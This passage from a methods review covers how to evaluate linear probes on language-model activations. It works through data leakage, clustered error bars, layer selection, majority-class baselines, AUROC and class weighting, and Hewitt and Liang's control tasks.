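The simplest way to divide the data is to assign tokens to the sets at random. If 80% of tokens go to training, 96% of validation tokens have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Neighbouring vectors share context, and stories repeat names. If "Lily" occurs six times in a passage, the probe will probably be trained on some occurrences and validated on the others. This leakage inflates validation accuracy because the probe is tested on material that overlaps with its training data. S and colleagues do not say whether they split by passage or by token.

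*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compares two ways of splitting purchase records, one of which lets identical items appear in both the training and test sets. That split overstated the accuracy of text classifiers by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The majority-class baseline barely changed, so comparing a probe with that baseline would not reveal the overstatement.

Leakage can also lower a probe's accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* uses pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, compared with 0.56 when the pairs stayed together.

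A leak between training and test data does not always explain a good result. *PRISM* (2026) audits a published probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being tested, and finds that 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their partner in the training data. But a classifier given only the words scored about 96% with or without the leak.

The remedy is to assign each whole document to a single set. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends choosing the set using a hash, a fixed number computed from the document's identifier. A seeded random shuffle would reassign documents whenever the dataset grows. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that leakage inflated earlier results and now uses code to check that the sets are separate.

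Even this leaves some duplicates in a left-to-right model. If two stories both open with "Once upon a time, there was a", the vectors for those words are identical in every layer. A careful researcher would drop test positions whose entire preceding text also begins a training document.

### Splitting by word

A probe for parts of speech or entities may memorise a label for each word instead of detecting the property. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tests for this on a Czech–English translation model. It splits the training sentences into halves, trains the probe on one half, and compares its accuracy on test words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other. Words in the two groups are therefore similarly rare. The table gives the accuracy of linear part-of-speech probes.

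| Vectors | Training sentences | Words seen in training | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% |
| Without context | 1,000 | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Without context | 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| With context | 50 | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| With context | 1,000 | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| With context | 30,000 | 95.8% | 95.9% |

The training set of S and colleagues would correspond to roughly 1,000 sentences. At that size, the gap was 14 points for vectors without context and less than one point for vectors with context. First-layer MLA latents also lack context, so memorisation is a particular concern there. The figures come from Czech words and a different kind of model, so they can indicate only the order of magnitude.

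A researcher can test the probe on unseen words by splitting the documents and then the vocabulary. The probe trains on one half of the vocabulary in the training documents and is tested on the other half in the test documents. Training vectors may still contain information about neighbouring words from the held-out half. This design does not work for token identity, because every test class would be missing from training, or for sentence boundaries, because they depend on a few punctuation marks.

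Splitting the data by word also requires a definition of "word". *Learning to Read Out* repeats its analysis with all forms of a lemma on the same side of the split, because "dog" with and without a preceding space would otherwise count as different items. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, held out whole words when probing for letters, but note that a held-out word can share its last token with a training word. Part of their result may therefore reflect memorised tokens.

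### How precise is the accuracy?

If $n$ test tokens are independent and the probe's accuracy is $a$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 95.5% on the 2,560 validation tokens of S and colleagues, this gives 0.41 points and a 95% interval from 94.7% to 96.3%. But tokens from one passage are not independent. A probe that misses an unusual name will probably miss it every time the name appears. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same group:

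$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i \neq j} (s_{ig} - a)(s_{jg} - a),$$

where $s_{ig}$ is one if the probe is right on token $i$ of passage $g$ and zero otherwise. On three benchmarks with grouped questions, the corrected error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the simple one.

When passages have equal length $m$ and tokens within a passage have an average correlation $\rho$, the correction multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. If the 2,560 tokens came from 20 whole passages of 128 tokens, a correlation of 0.05 would raise the standard error from 0.41 to 1.1 points. Drawing the same number of tokens from 200 passages would reduce it to about 0.5 points, so sampling more documents and fewer tokens from each gives a more precise estimate.

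The researcher can avoid the formula by resampling documents, a form of the bootstrap. This means drawing as many test documents as the original set contains, at random with replacement, and recomputing the accuracy. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Twenty passages is a small sample for either method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual standard-error intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

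A comparison between probes on the latent and the residual stream should use the same test tokens and the same resampled documents for both. Only the tokens on which the probes disagree then affect the comparison. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends using enough data to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the full-vector probe alone is right on 2% of tokens and the latent probe alone on 1%. An 80% chance of detecting this one-point difference would require about 2,350 independent tokens, and considerably more if errors cluster by passage.

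Running the probe with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on the split. The seed matters less for the fit in penalised softmax regression, because the loss has a single minimum that training should reach from any starting point. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) repeats five-fold cross-validation with five seeds, keeping related examples together, and reports the mean and spread. This spread does not replace the interval from resampling, because every repetition reuses the same documents.

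### Choosing the layer

The layer, like the penalty, should be chosen on the validation set. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest test accuracy will tend to pick one that scored above its true accuracy by chance. If eight layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest test accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by 1.4 standard errors on average. That is 0.6 percentage points using the simple standard error above, and more if errors cluster. Layers tested on the same tokens make many of the same errors, which reduces this excess.

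Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the probe's score by amounts that range from trivial to serious. Acharya and colleagues found an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 across 12 layers. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, found 0.034 on average and 0.191 at worst. In nine of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output only because the layer had been chosen on the test set.

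Picking the best layer inflates a probe's score more when the sample is small. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) probed Polish language models for whether a name was famous or invented, using 42 names of each kind. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and picked the best layer again each time, 5% of the shuffles reached an AUROC of at least 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model, so a result of 0.70 would have been unremarkable. Probes trained on the true labels scored at least 0.99, and still averaged at least 0.98 when Brzezinka chose the layer on one half of the names and tested it on the other.

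The same procedure gives a significance test. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shuffles the labels $B$ times, reruns the whole analysis including the search over layers, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that match or beat the real score}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of the 200 shuffles produces a match, $\hat{p}$ is about 0.005. Barez and colleagues also advise analysing the trend across layers as well as the peak. A high score at one layer, with much lower scores on either side, is more likely to be due to luck than a broad rise is.

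## The majority-class baseline and accuracy on unbalanced labels

If 95% of the test tokens lie outside names, a rule that labels every token "not a name" is 95% accurate without reading a single vector. The accuracy of such a rule is the majority-class baseline. If $n_c$ of the $n$ test tokens belong to class $c$, the baseline is

$$a_0 = \max_c \frac{n_c}{n}.$$

Uniform chance, $1/K$ for $K$ classes, is the expected accuracy of a random guess that gives every class the same probability. The largest class is at least as large as the average class, so $a_0 \ge 1/K$, with equality only when all classes are equally frequent. S and colleagues have one task of this kind, in which a probe predicts which of 16 bins of a 128-token passage a token falls into. If the bins are equally wide, uniform chance and the majority-class baseline are both 6.25%. For names the two differ widely, and comparing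 an accuracy of 95% with a "chance level" of 50% would make a useless probe look excellent.

### Where a probe with no information settles

A linear probe can reproduce the baseline exactly. With all weights set to zero, only the offsets remain in the softmax formula:

$$p(c) = \frac{\exp(b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(b_{c'})}.$$

The probe now assigns the same probabilities to every token. If $N_c$ of the $N$ training tokens belong to class $c$, the slope of the training loss with respect to $b_c$ is $p(c) - N_c/N$. The loss is therefore lowest when $p(c) = N_c/N$, so the probe always predicts the most common class in the training set. In a yes/no task with 4.5% positives, the single offset is $\ln(0.045/0.955) \approx -3.06$, which gives every token a 4.5% probability of being part of a name.

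The weight penalty pushes a probe towards always predicting the majority class, because it shrinks the weights but not the offsets. If the vectors contain no linearly readable information about the label, a heavy penalty will usually do best on the validation set, and the probe's accuracy will be at or near the baseline. If the penalty is too light, the probe fits chance patterns in the training data, and its accuracy on new tokens tends to fall below the baseline.

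### Which data split to use

The baseline and the probe should be evaluated on the same test tokens, but the baseline should predict the most common class in the training labels, since a real predictor has no access to the test labels. Usually the most common class is the same in both sets, so this choice does not affect the result.

The majority-class baseline can differ greatly depending on whether the majority label is taken from the training set or the test set. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), the test items require longer proofs than the training items, and in one task 99.0% of the training items are true, compared with 14.3% of the test items. Always predicting "true" therefore scores 14.3% on the test set, and always predicting "false" scores 85.7%. A classifier with 60% accuracy would look good next to the first baseline and bad next to the second, so a report of its accuracy should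 include both. Token probes face a milder version of this problem when they are trained on one kind of text and tested on another, because names are more frequent in some genres than in others.

### The same accuracy with and without information

Suppose that 115 of 2,560 test tokens are part of names. The number 115 is invented, but S and colleagues do report 95.5% accuracy for their name task on that many tokens, without a majority-class baseline. Never predicting "name" is right on 2,445 tokens, or 95.5%. Now take a probe that finds 80 of the 115 name tokens and raises 80 false alarms:

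| | Predicted "name" | Predicted "not a name" |
|---|---|---|
| In a name | 80 | 35 |
| Not in a name | 80 | 2,365 |

It classifies 80 + 2,365 = 2,445 tokens correctly, so its accuracy is also 95.5%. But it finds 70% of the name tokens and wrongly flags only 3% of the others, which would be impossible without information about names.

Compared with the rule that never predicts "name", each name token found adds one correct prediction and each false alarm removes one:

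$$a - a_0 = \frac{\text{names found} - \text{false alarms}}{n}.$$

A yes/no probe for a rare class beats the majority-class baseline only if more than half of its positive predictions are correct. This is hard to achieve when only one token in 22 is positive.

The information may even be too weak for the probe to predict that any token is in a name. Suppose a second probe can identify a group of 256 tokens, 102 of which are in names, but can't tell which 102. It gives each token in the group a 40% probability of being in a name and each of the other 2,304 tokens a probability of 0.6%. Since no probability reaches 50%, predicting "not a name" for every token gives the highest accuracy, which is again 95.5%. Yet a token in the first group is about 70 times as likely to be in a name as a token in the second.

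An accuracy equal to the baseline therefore does not show whether the vectors contain the information. A probe with no information would score this, but so do two quite informative probes.

### Measures that separate these cases

**Skill over baseline** expresses accuracy as the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

Skill is zero for both probes above. An accuracy of 97.5% on the same tokens would give a skill of 0.44, because the probe would make 64 errors instead of 115. Skill shows how little room for improvement a high baseline leaves, but it uses the same yes/no decisions as accuracy, so it misses the same information.

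**Balanced accuracy** averages, over the classes, the share of each class's tokens that the probe gets right. For the first probe this is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{115} + \frac{2{,}365}{2{,}445}\right) = 83.1\%.$$

Balanced accuracy measures how well the probe would do if all classes were equally common. According to the scikit-learn documentation, it drops to $1/K$ if a classifier's accuracy comes only from the imbalance. It still depends on the probe's threshold for predicting "yes". The second probe never predicts "yes", so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

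**Recall** is the share of name tokens that the probe finds, here 80/115 = 70%. **Precision** is the share of the tokens it labels as names that really are names, here 80/160 = 50%. These are the relevant figures for using the probe to pick out names. Precision depends on how common names are. In a text with half as many names per token, the first probe's precision would fall to about a third, even if it recognised names just as well.

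**AUROC** doesn't need a dividing line, because it only compares scores within pairs of a positive and a negative token. Ties count half. There are 115 × 2,445 = 281,175 such pairs. Suppose the first probe gives its 160 flagged tokens a probability of 50%, just enough for an alarm, and all the others a probability of 1.5%. The name token then scores higher in 80 × 2,365 = 189,200 pairs, and 89,175 pairs are ties:

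$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{189{,}200 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 89{,}175}{281{,}175} = 0.83.$$

When a probe outputs only two scores, one on each side of the 50% threshold, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. The second probe also outputs two scores, but both are below 50%, so it never predicts "name". Its AUROC is still 0.91, higher than the first probe's.

**Log-loss gain** measures how much the probe's probabilities improve on the class frequencies. The entropy of the labels,

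$$H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_c}{n},$$

is the average loss, in bits per token, of a probe that only gives the class frequencies. For 115 names in 2,560 tokens it is 0.264 bits. The gain is

$$G = H + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid z_i).$$

The first probe's loss is 0.165 bits, so its gain is 0.099 bits, or 37% of the entropy. The second probe's gain is 0.122 bits, or 46%. Unlike AUROC, this measure applies directly to tasks with many classes. It also penalises overconfidence, so a probe that ranks tokens well but gives extreme probabilities can have a negative gain.

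| | Never predicts "name" | 80 found, 80 false alarms | 256 tokens at 40%, no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Skill over baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Recall | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% | undefined |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Log-loss gain | 0 bits | 0.099 bits | 0.122 bits |

Measures that give weight to the rare class are also less precise than accuracy. The 70% recall is computed from 115 tokens, so even if the tokens are independent, its standard error is 4.3 points, about ten times the standard error of the accuracy.

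### How far the four tasks differ

The baseline for names depends heavily on what counts as a name. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026) labels 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. Of these, 23.1% refer to characters, so the baseline for a yes/no question would be 76.9%. About 60% of the references are pronouns and only 19% are proper nouns. If only the proper nouns counted, about 4.4% of tokens would be positive and the baseline would be close to 96%. The dataset leaves out most punctuation, and including it would raise the baseline slightly. Children's stories may repeat names more often, so these figures only indicate the order of magnitude.

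For sentence boundaries, the majority-class baseline is 90% if sentences average ten tokens and 93% if they average 15. If sentences average ten tokens and most end in a full stop, full stops make up nearly a tenth of all tokens. The baseline for token identity is then about 9%, from always predicting a full stop. This is low, but it is about 3,000 times the accuracy of guessing uniformly among 32,768 vocabulary entries.

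The majority-class baseline for syntactic role depends on the label scheme. Nouns are usually the largest class and make up somewhat less than a fifth of English text under the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. A scheme with seven classes merges some of these tags, so its baseline is probably between 20% and 30%. No single dependency relation is likely to cover much more than an eighth of the tokens.

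The table uses one rough estimate for each task and shows what an accuracy of 96% would mean.

| Task | Classes | Uniform chance | Estimated majority baseline | Skill at 96% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | 32,768 | 0.003% | 9% | 0.96 |
| Part of speech | 7 | 14.3% | 25% | 0.95 |
| Dependency relation | 37 | 2.7% | 12% | 0.95 |
| Part of a name | 2 | 50% | 95.5% | 0.11 |
| Ends a sentence | 2 | 50% | 90% | 0.60 |

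The five results would look identical on a bar chart of accuracies, but the name probe would have removed only a ninth of the baseline's errors. High skill on the other tasks is not conclusive either, because the majority-class baseline ignores which token it is labeling, and guessing each word's most common tag already gives about 92% accuracy on parts of speech.

### A probe far below the baseline

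In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would respond to a harmful request with an unsafe tool call (a command to external software). Each probe reads the vector at the last token of the input, before the response begins. They trained one probe per layer and chose the layer with the highest balanced accuracy on validation data. The table gives the results at the chosen layers, with skill computed from the published figures.

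| Model | Unsafe responses | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Skill | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 2,560 | 93.83% | 99.92% | −78 | 96.91% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 318 of 2,559 | 83.21% | 87.57% | −0.35 | 85.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,715 of 2,541 | 73.39% | 67.49% | 0.18 | 73.66% |

The Qwen probe has the highest accuracy and balanced accuracy of the three probes, but by far the lowest skill. It makes 79 times as many errors as the baseline.

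The Qwen figures fit only one set of counts, in which the probe flagged both unsafe responses and 158 safe ones, so 2 of its 160 flags were correct. The model answered each of 80 inputs 32 times, and all 32 responses to an input share the same vector and therefore the same prediction. The 160 flags therefore come from only five inputs.

Both unsafe responses also come from the same family of related requests. If the probe had missed them and raised the same false alarms, its balanced accuracy would have been 47% instead of 97%. When the researchers resampled the 11 families to estimate uncertainty, 3,491 of 10,000 resamples contained no unsafe response, which left balanced accuracy undefined. They warn that even a narrow interval from the remaining resamples is little evidence of whether the chosen layer is reliable. The high balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence of decodable information,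 and the low accuracy is no evidence against it.

The Ministral result is more informative because it has 318 unsafe responses. The probe's accuracy is four points below the baseline, but its balanced accuracy is 85%, so the vectors probably contain information about the coming response. Bonás and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in training, which makes alarms more frequent and helps explain how a probe with high balanced accuracy can still fall below the baseline on accuracy.

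### The case for AUROC and the case against it

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) study when a model should speak up in a group conversation, which is the right choice at about 13% of the decision points. They use AUROC as their main measure of what a probe can decode. They argue that accuracy hardly reflects whether the vectors distinguish the two cases, because always predicting silence is already about 87% accurate. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so a badly placed threshold does not affect it.

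*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, leaves out AUROC because it averages over all possible false-alarm rates, including rates that nobody would accept in practice. The study instead reports balanced accuracy, average precision and the share of positives found at a fixed false-alarm rate. In the name example, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 245 wrongly flagged tokens, more than twice the number of tokens in names, and most of the range that AUROC covers is above 10%.

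A probe's AUROC can remain high even when its recall at a fixed false-alarm rate drops sharply. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to detect unsafe responses in one model and applied them to another. On one dataset, AUROC fell from 94.9% for probes tested on the model they were trained on to 86.4% for transferred probes. Recall at a false-alarm rate of 10% fell much further, from 82.0% to 63.5%.

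The disagreement is largely about purpose. AUROC is well suited to testing whether a latent contains information about names, because that is a question about ranking and doesn't depend on a particular false-positive rate. Precision and recall are better for judging whether someone could use the latent to find the names in a story.

Average precision, a common compromise, weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there, so it emphasises the highest-scoring tokens. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of positives, which makes results on different datasets hard to compare. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trains probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning steps, and errors make up 36.4% of one test set and 22.1% of another. An average precision of 0.40 would be barely above chance on the first set and nearly twice chance on the second.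 The paper reports AUROC alongside a precision–recall measure for this reason.

AUROC is undefined unless the test set contains at least one token of each class. Bakker and Louizos could use only two of three runs for one model because the other run's test set contained no unsafe responses, and Vera omits confidence intervals where resampling leaves only one class. For tasks with several classes, the researcher has to compare each class with all the others and average the results. This is manageable for seven parts of speech, but log-loss gain is more practical for token identity because most of the vocabulary never occurs in the test set.

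### Class weights and resampling

A researcher can also respond to imbalance by changing the training. The usual method multiplies each token's loss by a weight that is larger for rare classes. Bei and colleagues use the standard formula

$$w_c = \frac{N}{K N_c},$$

which gives every class the same total weight. With 460 name tokens among 10,240 training tokens, each name token has a weight of 11.1 and each other token 0.52, so one name counts as much as 21 other tokens.

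In the ideal case, weighting only moves the dividing line. It multiplies the probe's odds for "name" by 21 by adding 3.06 to the offset. If the probe finds nothing, it now gives every token a 50% probability of being a name instead of 4.5%. Otherwise, it predicts "name" whenever the vector makes a name more likely than its overall frequency of 4.5%.

Weighting would make the second probe in the name example flag all 256 tokens in its higher group. Its accuracy would fall from 95.5% to 93.5%, and its balanced accuracy would rise from 50% to 91%. AUROC would stay at 0.91, because the order of the tokens would not change. The large gain in balanced accuracy would not mean the probe had extracted more information.

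A weighted probe also gives probabilities that are too high for rare classes. If it learns nothing from the features, its log loss is one bit per token, nearly four times the entropy of the labels. Before computing the log-loss gain, a researcher should subtract the 3.06 from the offset or fit the probe without weights.

Mendi and Bent saw a similar shift when they fine-tuned a whole model rather than a probe. They raised the share of "speak" examples in the training data and left the test data unchanged:

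| Share of "speak" in training | Average F1 of the two classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.536 | 0.637 |
| 13% | 0.455 | not measured |
| 38% | 0.372 | not measured |
| 50% | 0.357 | 0.66 |

The decisions got worse as the training share moved away from the true 13%, but the final AUROC was no lower than the original. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision boundary moved while the ability to tell the cases apart remained. The 95% interval for the final AUROC runs from 0.58 to 0.74, so a moderate change in either direction is still possible.

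Weights can also change the direction a probe learns, because they give a few rare examples a strong influence on the fit. Bakker and Louizos compared weighted and unweighted linear probes on two safety datasets. When they tested the probes on the same model they had trained them on, weighting changed AUROC by +0.4 points on one dataset and −0.2 on the other. When they transferred the probes to other models, weighting lowered AUROC by 2.1 and 0.9 points. Weighting helped a more complex probe that also learns which tokens to attend to, but that probe still did worse overall than the linear one.

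Other evidence for weighting is less direct. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), which uses a probe to identify the news sources a question refers to, reports that an unweighted probe did no better than a simple text search. But that probe also used a middle layer and only the last token's vector, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, where 26% of the training steps contain errors, gives its rarer class a weight of 3 and finds similar results for any weight between 2 and 5.

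Resampling changes the training set. Repeating each name token 21 times has much the same effect as giving it a weight of 21. Discarding other tokens until the classes balance has the same effect on the dividing line but loses 9,320 of the 9,780 negative examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results favour keeping the negatives when positives are scarce, and they also found that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling.

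Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried a third option, in which a language model wrote additional positive examples for spam detection. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number of positives tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, and they suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

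Weights can't make up for a lack of variety in the examples either. In Bei and colleagues' data, the rarest class, words that express causality, has 17 training examples and a weight of 42. The full dataset has 25 examples of this class, but they include only seven different words, and 11 of the examples are "for". The weighted probe found six of the eight test examples, but half of its predictions of this class were wrong. With so few different words, it may have learned to recognize those words rather than causality.

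Weighting also affects which comparison is fair. Bei and colleagues report 94% accuracy for their weighted probe and 47% for a probe with the same weighting on random vectors. But 70.1% of the tokens belong to the class "others", so always predicting "others" would score 23 points higher than the random-vector probe. Their weighted probe makes 80% fewer errors than this baseline, which is a strong result. The 47-point gap between the two probes overstates the improvement, because weighting pushed the random-vector probe away from the majority class.

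## Controls stricter than the majority class

A probe that reaches 96% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, when the most common tag covers 25% of tokens, has learned something, but the margin does not show what. The probe may have memorised a tag for each word during training, so that the vector only has to identify the word. Or the vector may encode a simpler property that correlates with the tag, such as an "-ly" ending or the token's position in the text. Stricter controls isolate one such shortcut and measure how much accuracy it yields by itself.

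### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorisation. A control task keeps the texts and the set of labels but gives each distinct word a random label that applies to all its occurrences. For part of speech, they drew each word's label from the 45 Penn Treebank tags, in proportion to how often each tag appears in the corpus. "Dog" might become a preposition and "ran" a determiner.

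Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can succeed only if the vector identifies the word and the probe has learned that word's label. Its accuracy cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose word occurs in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = a_{\text{real}} - a_{\text{control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. They compared a linear probe with one with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also probed an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

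| Vectors | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | one hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | one hidden layer | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |

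On layer 1, the two probes are almost equally good at real tags, but the probe with a hidden layer is far better at random ones. The linear probe would have to sort tens of thousands of words into arbitrary groups with only one weight vector per tag. It still gets 71% of the random tags right, probably because a small number of common words make up much of any text. The larger probe has enough weights to store most of the random word-to-tag assignments. Its extra 0.1 points on real tags are therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds grammatical information that a linear probe misses.

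When Hewitt and Liang shrank the linear probe by limiting its weight matrix to rank 10, selectivity rose to 33.0 and accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.2 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the usual remedy, did not reliably help. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorising a label for each word. S and colleagues used 10,240 training positions, about 1% of the tokens Hewitt and Liang used. This should limit memorisation, although children's stories repeat a small vocabulary, which makes memorisation easier.

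### How to read selectivity

Selectivity does not measure the share of accuracy that would remain without memorisation. Words with the same tag often have similar vectors, so real tags are easier to learn word by word than random ones. A probe could therefore have high selectivity even if its vectors contained nothing about context. For example, the linear probe's selectivity is 20.6 on the untrained network, which has learned nothing about how words combine.

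Selectivity can also be negative when the information is present. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Pythia, a family of open language models, to predict how far a word is from its head and how deep it is in the sentence's syntax tree. Selectivity rose during the model's training but stayed negative throughout. These properties depend mostly on context, so looking up a random label for each word was easier for the probe than predicting the real one.

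Selectivity can mislead when comparing two kinds of vector. Probes on ELMo's second layer have lower accuracy than probes on its first layer but higher selectivity, because words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity rather than better grammatical information. A compressed latent that had lost some token identity would produce the same pattern, and its higher selectivity would not mean that it held more grammatical information than the residual stream. A report should therefore give the task accuracy and the control accuracy as well as their difference.

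### The objection from prompting

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that premise in *Probing via Prompting*. Their method replaces the external classifier with the language model. They append the word in question to the sentence, prepend a sequence of 200 trained vectors, and have GPT-2 predict the tag as its next token. They ran this method and two ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters.

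| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Reset, real tags | Reset, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The two controls support different conclusions about prompting. Prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task, which gives it the lowest selectivity of the three methods. But on the reset model it barely beat the majority class, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it learns little on its own. They conclude that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe, because all three methods did much worse on random tags after the reset.

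High control accuracy requires vectors that identify the word and a probe that can store a label for it. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this, since the same linear probe scores 71.2% on the control task with one ELMo layer and 65.2% with the next. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank probing methods or models.

But the objection doesn't rule out memorisation by prompting. Prompting can attach arbitrary tags to most words in GPT-2, with a score of 74.48%, so it could also have memorised many of the real tags. Results on the reset model don't exclude this, because prompting may fail there only because it lacks access to the word. The controls agree better for linear probes. Their selectivity on GPT-2 is 40.8 points, and their accuracy on real tags falls by 51 points after the reset.

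### What the word alone predicts

A control task tests whether a probe could learn an arbitrary table that maps words to labels. A more direct control is to measure the accuracy of a table built from the real labels. On the test set, this table predicts each word's most common label in the training set, or the majority class if the word is unseen. For parts of speech in newspaper English, it reaches 92%. A probe at 96% removes half of the table's errors, compared with 95% of the errors of a 25% majority baseline.

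Hard test items need a word-level baseline as well as a majority-class one. Wang and colleagues use a probe that reads a vector just before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common form is right 66.9% of the time, and guessing from the last token alone is right 84.7% of the time. The researchers kept only sentences with misleading nouns before the verb, such as "the keys to the cabinet hang by the door". This selection probably created a new shortcut, because a singular noun just before the verb now often signals a plural verb.

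A table gives no prediction for words it doesn't contain, whereas a probe may classify a new adverb correctly from its ending. A stricter control trains the same linear classifier on the token's input embedding, which holds traces of spelling but no context. In a model whose first layer uses MLA, the first-layer latent serves the same purpose. If a probe on a later layer is more accurate than this control, the gain must come from context or from further processing of the token.

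### What the surface text predicts

When labels describe a whole text, probe accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline built from that text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. The model can answer correctly, refuse, or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). A linear probe predicts the outcome from the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins.

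Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the vectors. One used the words of the question, and another used features such as its length and the year it mentions. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added the expected difficulty. The table shows the majority class next to the best of these four.

| What the probe predicts | Majority | Best text baseline | Probe | Margin over majority | Margin over text |
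|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +12.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | +13.8 | −2.5 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +36.0 | +3.0 |
| Refusal rather than wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +16.2 | +7.4 |

All four probes beat the majority class, but most of the signal for correct answers disappears when the probes are compared with text features. For obscure questions, the probe does worse than the text features. The probe for recent events has the largest margin over the majority class, but nearly all of it comes from the year in the question. The refusal probe has the largest margin over the text features, about four times the variation between its test folds. Both margins for correct answers are within the variation between folds.

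Small margins also call for caution because Kazei picked the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four text baselines, which slightly favours the probe even when the vectors add nothing. The control doesn't always remove the signal, though. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe for correct answers beat the text baseline by 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

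Because the vector is computed from the text, a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. Beating a word-count baseline therefore shows only that the vector makes something linearly readable that simple features of the text do not, not that the information is absent from the text. The same holds for a compressed latent, which is a function of the tokens up to its position.

### Shuffled labels and fixed positions

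Later papers use the term "control task" more loosely than Hewitt and Liang did in 2019. Barez and colleagues describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that a word keep the same label each time it appears. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigns one of four random answers to each question. A probe can only guess the labels of questions outside its training set, so its accuracy on them should stay near 25%. "Selectivity" is then little more than the probe's real-task accuracy minus chance, and is not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

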